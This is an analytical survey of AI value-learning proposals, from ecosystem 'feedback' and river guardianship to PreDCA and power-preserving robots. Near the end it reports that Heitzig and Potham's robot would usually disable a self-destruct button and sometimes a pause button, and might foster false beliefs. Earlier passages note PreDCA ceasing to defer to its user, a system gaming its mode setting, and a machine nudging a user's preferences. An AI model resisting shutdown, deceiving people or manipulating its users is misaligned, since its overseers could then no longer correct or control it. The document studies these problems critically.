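An ecosystem could matter morally even if it has no preferences. Having preferences means favouring some outcomes over others. A tree without preferences may still have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Something can also be valuable without having either, since a cave painting can be worth protecting although nothing is good or bad for the painting.

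Ecocentrism is the view that whole ecosystems matter morally in their own right. In its best-known source, *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), Aldo Leopold judges actions by whether they tend to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, quotes Leopold's proposal to enlarge the community to include soils, waters, plants and animals, and asks whether he meant a moral community or simply a set of things that depend on one another.

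The philosopher Holmes Rolston sets out the obvious objection that the parts of an organism work together, while organisms only struggle against each other. Black walnut trees poison their neighbours, and the chokecherry feeds blackbirds only to get its seeds spread. Ecocentrists can accept all of this and still hold that the system matters because it produces and sustains every organism in it. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, because it bases the ecosystem's importance on what the ecosystem does and so doesn't need the members to share a purpose.

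The claim that ecosystems have interests is harder to defend. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault, 2018) discusses a challenge based on Wayne Sumner's criticism of objective theories of welfare. These theories hold that something can be good for you whatever your attitude to it. Oil is good for an engine in the sense that it keeps the engine running, but few people think we owe oil to engines. Someone who says clean water is good for a lake has to explain how the lake differs from the engine.

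In *Where Value Resides*, Greaves and Read (2015) distinguish the source of value from its locus, the thing that has value. A marsh can be a locus of value without valuing anything itself. They locate the source in encounters between living beings, not in humans alone, so a heron that fishes in the marsh would be part of how the marsh comes to have value. Whether the source is humans alone or these wider encounters, a value learner could find evidence about the marsh's value by studying the people and animals to whom it matters, without ascribing a utility function to the marsh.

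### Earth feedback

Morris and Peng argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves out animals, ecosystems and the stability of the planet because it uses only human preferences. Their proposed "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback" would also account for what planetary systems need to remain stable. The evidence would come from climate models, sensors, Indigenous ecological knowledge, databases of products' environmental impacts, and scientific limits on damage to the Earth's systems. An assistant asked to plan a factory's output would show the effects on water and wildlife alongside the profits and leave the choice to people.

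Calling sensor data "feedback" is misleading, because a phosphorus reading from a lake is evidence of how much phosphorus there is, whereas a rater's choice between two answers is evidence of what the rater prefers. Somebody still has to decide how much phosphorus is too much. Stability doesn't always settle this, since a shallow lake can be stable either with clear water and plants or with murky water full of algae. People who restore murky lakes usually want the clear state because they value it, and they may have to work against the lake's tendency to stay as it is.

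Morris and Peng recognise much of this. They say that combining carbon levels, extinction rates and water shortages into one training signal would require value judgements as important as the technical ones, and they call the proposal conceptual. They also suggest that independent evaluators test whether AI models mention environmental costs without being asked. That test seems worth having whether or not ecosystems have preferences.

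### Two people who speak for a river

New Zealand has appointed people to speak for an ecosystem in law. Its Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled claims by the Māori tribes (iwi) of the Whanganui River. The Act recognises the river as an indivisible and living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its physical and metaphysical elements, and makes it a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

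The Act also answers the boundary question by defining the river to include its tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, the subsoil of its bed and the airspace above the water. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, the Act doesn't affect existing private property rights in the river or anyone's rights to the water, fish or plants. The legal person therefore has control over much less than the whole living river.

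Two people form Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests and consistently with four intrinsic values, including the inalienable connection between the river and its people. They must also promote the river's health and well-being, which the Act defines to include social, cultural and economic health.

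Early on, the guardians dealt with the removal of power lines across the river and a change to the plans for a cycle bridge, according to the NZ Herald. Development has continued. Resilience describes a project to revitalise the river's port in which the four values guide decisions, and Morris and Peng report that the port received consent for dredging in 2025. The arrangement seems to have done more to change how people make decisions about the river than to stop them from using it.

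The choice of guardians matters a great deal. When an Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons in 2017, it appointed serving officials as their guardians. Morris and Peng point out that these officials came from the same administration that had failed to control the rivers' pollution. India's Supreme Court suspended the order within months.

Te Pou Tupua is a proxy of the kind Baum suggested, so its decisions are evidence about the two guardians. If new guardians opposed a bridge that their predecessors would have accepted, a model of "the river's preferences" would change even though the river had not changed. For many Whanganui Māori the river is an ancestor, and the ecological models don't refute this. Even someone who is sure that the river has a will of its own has to learn about that will from people who know the river well, so the learner should record whose judgement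 it is using.

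## The case for modelling local, well-defined agents

The two people who speak for the Whanganui River can explain their decisions and be challenged on them, but a value learner can't question the river itself. This difference is part of a broader argument that value learners should model only local, well-defined agents and leave everything larger to other methods.

A local agent is a bounded system that a learner models in a limited setting over a limited period. It is well defined if a model that ascribes preferences to it predicts its choices better than alternative models do, and if it can answer questions and object to the learner's conclusions.

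A woman who lets an assistant book her train tickets this spring meets these conditions. Her whole life is a worse target because her tastes will change and nobody can yet consult her 80-year-old self. The passengers on her train, taken together, are worse still, because separate models would predict their journeys better than one model of the whole group, and no passenger can answer for the rest. But the definition doesn't require a single person, so the fishers' cooperative, with its quota and yearly meeting, may also qualify.

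### Four premises

The argument for modelling such agents rests on these claims:

- A learner can't infer preferences from behaviour without a rationality model.
- Researchers have usable rationality models for individual people and for few other things.
- A learner can correct its mistakes only where someone can tell it that it is wrong.
- Modelling people separately keeps the weight that each person's interests receive open to view.

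Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we need a rationality model, but whether our existing models of people are usable is more open to dispute. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the noisy-choice formula leaves out people's sensitivity to the wording of a question, their loss aversion, and their poor judgement of very high and very low probabilities. Researchers could add known biases to the formula one at a time, but they would miss any that psychologists haven't discovered.

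These are serious faults, but the premise only compares people with other candidates. Psychologists can test a model of human error on new people, whereas it isn't clear what would count as an error for a forest or a national economy.

Suppose the woman takes the 7:10 train on 18 working days out of 20, and her assistant infers that she likes early starts. She can correct it in one sentence by explaining that she takes that train because her son's school opens at eight. If a learner inferred from timetables that a whole city liked early starts, residents would give it many different explanations, and none of those explanations would be the city's own.

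The word "only" is slightly too strong, because a failed prediction can also expose a mistake. When the school holidays begin and the woman switches to the 9:40, the assistant has a reason to reconsider. But some mistakes, such as confusing a strong preference with careful choosing, never cause a failed prediction, and correcting them requires outside evidence.

If a robot's designers model Ruth and Sam separately, they have to write down how much each one counts. A model of the pair's pooled choices sets those weights without anyone deciding on them. But a company could model its users one by one and still keep the weights in the finished system secret, which would give up most of the benefit of making them explicit.

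### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes of what it could mean for a machine to learn what he wants. An ambitious learner learns his preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing his goals if he died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want if humanity disappeared. A narrow learner learns, for example, that he is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without adding new ones. It corrects errors he would recognise as errors but doesn't replace his short-term plans with very different ones.

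Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning by its result, a system that produces the behaviour people want in some narrow domain without being expected to generalise to new circumstances. The simplest example is imitating a person.

The ambitious version has trouble even with unlimited data. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes the learner can place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. A commenter objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now and keeping her real memories. The commenter then proposed first learning how she would like to live while she works out her values, and learning those values later. Shah pointed out that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want to live,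 and the commenter thought he probably was mistaken.

Narrow learning avoids most of these difficulties, but Christiano raises an obvious worry about it. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than we can, and we will eventually want to use them. He gives three reasons to think that narrow learning can still take us a long way:

- People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding what they want. A machine could pursue these with all its ingenuity.
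- A machine that understands what someone is trying to do in the short term could help her think more carefully, and she could use the result to settle larger questions.
- People with good assistants may be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves.

In each case, the machine can keep asking questions as circumstances change. This seems a strong reply where only the user is affected. But people often compete when "gaining resources", so a thousand assistants that all pursue this goal well may leave their users no better off. "Staying in control" is also less narrow than it sounds, because the machine has to recognise whether the user is in control in situations nobody has met before. Christiano accepts that the machine would need a robust version of this idea, and says that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems is not yet well understood.

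### Building one person's utility function

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda is local in a different way. It aims for a complete utility function, but only for one person at about one moment. Since behaviour alone can't supply this, Armstrong looks inside the person's thinking for what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a person's comparison of two situations that differ in one respect within their mental model of the world, such as being rich rather than poor, or avoiding an alley rather than risking a mugging. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

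The method would first collect a person's partial preferences and their strengths, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that don't push her towards an answer. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to situations she hasn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Her preferences about her own preferences would raise or lower the weights in that sum. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level.

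For example, a man is deciding whether to take a job abroad:

| What he would rather have | First weight | Weight after he considers what he wants to care about | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near his mother | 6 | 6 | Staying |
| Interesting work | 4 | 4 | Going |
| More money | 3 | 1.5 | Going |

Going wins 7 to 6 at first. But he also wishes he cared less about money, and if that wish halves the weight on money, staying wins 6 to 5.5.

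The method should keep a person's false beliefs out of the values it infers. If someone wants to date a particular person because she expects it to make her happy and respected, the method records the wish for happiness and respect, and a machine using the method would steer her away if the relationship would bring neither. The method doesn't correct bad values, so a cruel person gets a cruel utility function. It also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where ordinary concepts may no longer apply.

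Armstrong gave his approach a more than 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other methods. One commenter doubted that a machine could extend some partial preferences. For example, the commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no way of telling which physical systems have them.

Armstrong expects that if a machine tells someone what she really prefers, she will almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving her in building the utility function, and also that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the machine to shift her preferences subtly towards it. But her ability to object is one of the main reasons for modelling a local agent like her instead of something larger. A machine that shifted her preferences until she agreed would lose the evidence that her objection provides.

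### A model for each person

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) applies the local approach to everyone at once. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* quotes the book's principles for designing machines: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

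In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell's answer to people who ask whose values he wants to put into machines. Russell says he doesn't want to put any in, and that a machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer. It could in principle keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell says this isn't too much to ask, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles.

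The comparison shows that storing the models is feasible, but inferring them is harder. Russell's machines would have to separate what someone wants from what she can't resist, which a profile that only predicts clicks doesn't have to do, and they would have little evidence about most people. He expects them to start with a general picture of human preferences, drawn partly from sources such as novels, and refine it as they learn more about each person. A new user's separate model would therefore consist mostly of assumptions about people in general, and would become specific to her only as she acted and answered questions.

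### Finding the user without being told

All these proposals assume that someone has already told the machine which things in the world are people. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), tries to avoid this assumption. The AI considers many hypotheses about the whole world, each of which describes the AI from outside, as part of that world. The hypotheses also describe which programs are running, including whatever a brain computes. A program counts as running if the world would look different had its output been different.

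The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who switched it on is a precursor. Her cat is one too, because it could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps distant aliens who chose not to invade are as well.

The AI then classifies the agents. A rough model of human thinking would rule out the cat, and a test of how directly an agent and the AI affect each other would rule out the aliens. The AI also rejects any hypothesis with a hostile precursor, such as someone running a simulation to deceive it.

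Finally, the AI infers the user's utility function and acts on it. It uses only what she did before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing her. If there are several users, it combines their utility functions.

For the inference, the probability of a utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (probability that a random policy does at least as well by U).

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A likely utility function is therefore simple, and the user scores far higher on it than she would by chance.

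Suppose a shopper visits a market stall that always has ten kinds of produce, four of them red, and picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. Say that "pick red things" takes 5 bits to describe and the exact list takes 20. Someone picking at random would pick four red things 2.56% of the time and match the exact list once in 10,000 tries.

| Utility function | 2^(−K) | Chance of doing as well at random | Score |
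|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 1/32 | 0.0256 | 1.22 |
| Pick exactly this list | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |

"Pick red things" wins by 128 to 1, which is the sensible answer. But a commenter on a summary of PreDCA pointed out a possible problem with long records. If a program of 1,005 bits reproduces every choice the shopper makes, a utility function could reward agreeing with that program, which is Mindermann and Armstrong's absurd but perfectly rational explanation again. As she keeps shopping, the length of that function barely changes, while the chance that random choices would match the program keeps shrinking. With the numbers above, this function overtakes "pick red things" after 500 picks, and a human life contains many more choices than that.

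Kosoy also notes that the definition of a precursor may have conceptual gaps and that she has no concrete plan for building the classifier. Once a PreDCA AI is confident that it has identified the user and the user's utility function, it will largely stop deferring to the user, except as far as that utility function requires. This protects the user from manipulation but makes an early mistake very hard to correct.

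### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that learning a reward function is reasonable for local tasks. People buying groceries are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and people planning a journey trade time against comfort. A single number can represent such trade-offs fairly well, and a system that only buys groceries can do only limited harm if that number is wrong.

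The ratings that developers collect are also local. A rater judges which answer follows the instructions better, not which would make her life go better. Designers could learn a separate reward for each value and change the weights between settings, such as when the user selects a different mode. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this adequate for sufficiently limited systems, but warn that a system might gain by manipulating which setting it is in.

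They propose that a general-purpose system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Different systems would follow different standards.

In a simple case, a pupil using her school's homework tutor at ten o'clock at night wants the answers. Her parents and teachers want her to learn, and on most days she wants that too. They might all agree that the tutor should give two hints before an answer. The tutor would still need a local model of the pupil to choose useful hints, but it would follow the agreed rule when using that model.

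Agreeing on standards for a particular role has an advantage over combining whole utility functions, because people who disagree about how to live can still agree about what a tutor should do. But somebody has to decide who has a stake, which is Baum's question of standing. People with little bargaining power may also accept a standard that serves them badly. Standards never cover every case either, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that formal methods for reasoning about arguments and duties could help where there is no human precedent.

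| Proposal | Whom it models | Main evidence | Whether people can correct it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow value learning | A user with a task | Behaviour and answers | Yes, if it keeps asking |
| Armstrong's agenda | One person at about one moment | Her mental models | Uncertain, since it might change her mind instead |
| Russell's separate models | Every person | All human behaviour | Yes, while the machine remains uncertain |
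| PreDCA | The user before the AI existed | Her earlier behaviour | Hardly, once the AI is confident |
| Standards for roles | Whoever the role requires | Agreement among those affected | Yes, by renegotiating |

### Whether people are any better defined than groups

Individual people are composite too, so stopping at them may seem arbitrary. *The AI is the model* adds that there is no one true level of abstraction for finding a person's preferences. For example, a man can want to go to the gym only in a description of the world that includes him, going and gyms, and a description of his atoms includes none of these.

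Still, the argument for local agents only needs a level at which predictions work and somebody can reply, whether or not that level is the true one. A woman's conflicting wants rarely matter for booking trains, but they matter a great deal for keeping to a diet, where a learner may have to model her evening and morning preferences separately. Even then, she remembers both and will live with the consequences, so she can say how she wants to settle the conflict, although her answer may itself be biased towards the morning. Humanity has nobody who can answer for it in this way, so the difference between the two cases is large, even if it is one of degree.

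### Decisions that people share

Modelling people separately may seem to postpone the problem of aligning a machine with humans in general. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) says that humans aren't aligned with one another at any level of organisation above the individual, which would make that problem very hard.

Russell answers, as Gardels also reports, that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would respect these differences automatically. Decisions that affected only people in China or only Americans would reflect the values of the group affected. Decisions that affected both would need trade-offs, whoever made them. This is correct, and it shows that many decisions don't require weighing the two groups' values against each other. But the sum is defined only once someone has put everyone's utilities on one scale, and people's choices don't reveal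 that scale.

Preferences about other people also make it harder to combine utilities. Armstrong leaves this step out of his agenda, but in *Combining individual preference utility functions* he notes that many people's preferences concern what others do or experience, including which religion or culture they follow. Even kind preferences distort a sum. Suppose two parents each count their daughter's utility in full as part of their own. A gain of 1 for her raises the total by 3, while the same gain for an orphan raises it by 1. A designer could remove preferences about others before adding, but parents would hardly recognise the remainder as what they want. Armstrong suggests removing only the hostile preferences.

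The objection is therefore right that local modelling postpones aggregation. But postponing it has some value, because people can see what they disagree about before anyone resolves the disagreement, whereas in a pooled model it has already been resolved.

A learner can also serve its user perfectly and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's, taking into account everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the program picks up race from names, addresses and schools, so it is not directly aligned. In another, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people engaged. It works, but political polarisation rises sharply and Mark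 carries on, so the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

The two fishers show that accurate local models can harm even the users themselves. Without help, each overfishes on about 88% of days and mistakenly holds back on the rest, which raises the average payoff to 1.24 each. If each has an assistant that knows his payoffs and removes his mistakes, both overfish every day and the payoff falls to 1 each.

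Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems to solve this kind of problem, and don't think a better model of the operator would solve it. They accept that nobody can write down a complete ranking of outcomes for society, but think a partial one is possible and will often be enough. For example, hardly anyone would rank an empty lake above a full one.

Local models can help with such arrangements. An assistant can't learn from watching a fisher how much he loses to the other man's nets, but it can ask him. If both fishers say they would accept a quota binding on both, their assistants could propose one, and each would get 3. The quota would still have to be enforced, which modelling can't do.

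A learner that looks only at individuals may also misread people who act as members of a group. A fisher who voted against the quota may keep to it because the cooperative decided on it. If the learner models him alone, it might conclude that he likes small catches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences that depend on social norms and on other people's preferences, which would partly explain his behaviour. It may be simpler to model the cooperative as a second local agent. Korinek and Balwit count organisations and governments as agents whenever it is useful to describe them as pursuing goals. The case for local agents requires more than usefulness, including someone with the authority to say that the model has got the cooperative wrong.

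### Those who cannot answer

The local approach works poorly for animals and future people. A dog can't discuss its preferences, but it can give a learner some correction by refusing food or pulling away from a gate. A wild fish can give much less correction, and someone who will be born in 2126 can't give any.

A system that only maximises the utilities it has inferred gives no weight to anything else. A designer can still protect fish by setting a limit on pollution, and can protect future people by appointing someone to represent them.

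Suppose a system that models only current local residents compares two dams. The residents rate the first at 50 and the second at 48, but the first will silt up and flood the valley in a century. Unless someone has added a rule against it, the system chooses the first for a two-point gain in ratings, even though the flood would harm people it doesn't model. Anyone who adopts the local approach therefore has to add such rules, and the argument for local agents doesn't determine how strict they should be.

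### Protecting people's options instead of inferring their goals

Some researchers would stop inferring goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's preferences change and that behaviour doesn't identify them. Their robot tries to keep people able to reach many different goals, without forming beliefs about which ones they have.

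For each person the robot considers a wide set of possible goals and estimates the probability that she could reach each one if she tried. With the suggested settings, her power in bits is

log₂ (sum over goals of probability²).

Someone who can choose freely among eight certain outcomes has 3 bits. Unreliable goals count for less because the probabilities of success are squared. If she instead had four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she would have 0 bits.

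The robot then combines everyone's power in a way that favours people with little of it. When outcomes are certain, this means keeping the sum of 1 / (number of options) over all the people low.

| Ann's options | Ben's options | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

Taking away Ann's last real choice is never worth it, however many options Ben gains. Among people with plenty of choice, one person's gain can justify another's loss. Taking one option from someone with 100 is worth it only if another person with 100 gains at least two, or someone with 200 gains at least five.

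In a test on a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square he wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the square. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, because this let him reach more places.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how the robot would behave in other simple situations. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible and would tend to divide resources equally. It might also encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and occasionally it might disable a pause button. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

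Although the robot doesn't infer goals, it still needs a rationality model. People make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu, so the robot limits the number of options it offers. With the settings above, the best number is about e^b − 1, where b again measures how reliably the person chooses. That gives about six options if b is 2 and about nineteen if b is 3. A robot that overestimates b will offer her too many options and calculate that her power has increased.

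Measuring power in bits also requires a list of possible goals. If the list treats ten varieties of apple as ten goals, a woman who can buy any of them but can't leave her village seems to have more power than one who can only choose whether to stay or go. A coarser list that counts all apples as one goal would reverse the comparison. Using bits for everyone lets us compare people's power, but the result depends on the list somebody has chosen.

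The robot also needs a list of people. Because the method requires no evidence of what anyone wants, it could in principle cover babies and people not yet born, which is an advantage over inferring preferences. But ten people with 100 options each give a total of 0.10, and if an eleventh is born and also has 100 options, the total rises to 0.11. The robot therefore counts the birth as a loss unless it gives the others enough new options to offset the increase. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human might cause problems in very large settings, as with any other approach to alignment, but in this example a population problem already arises when one person is added to a group of ten.
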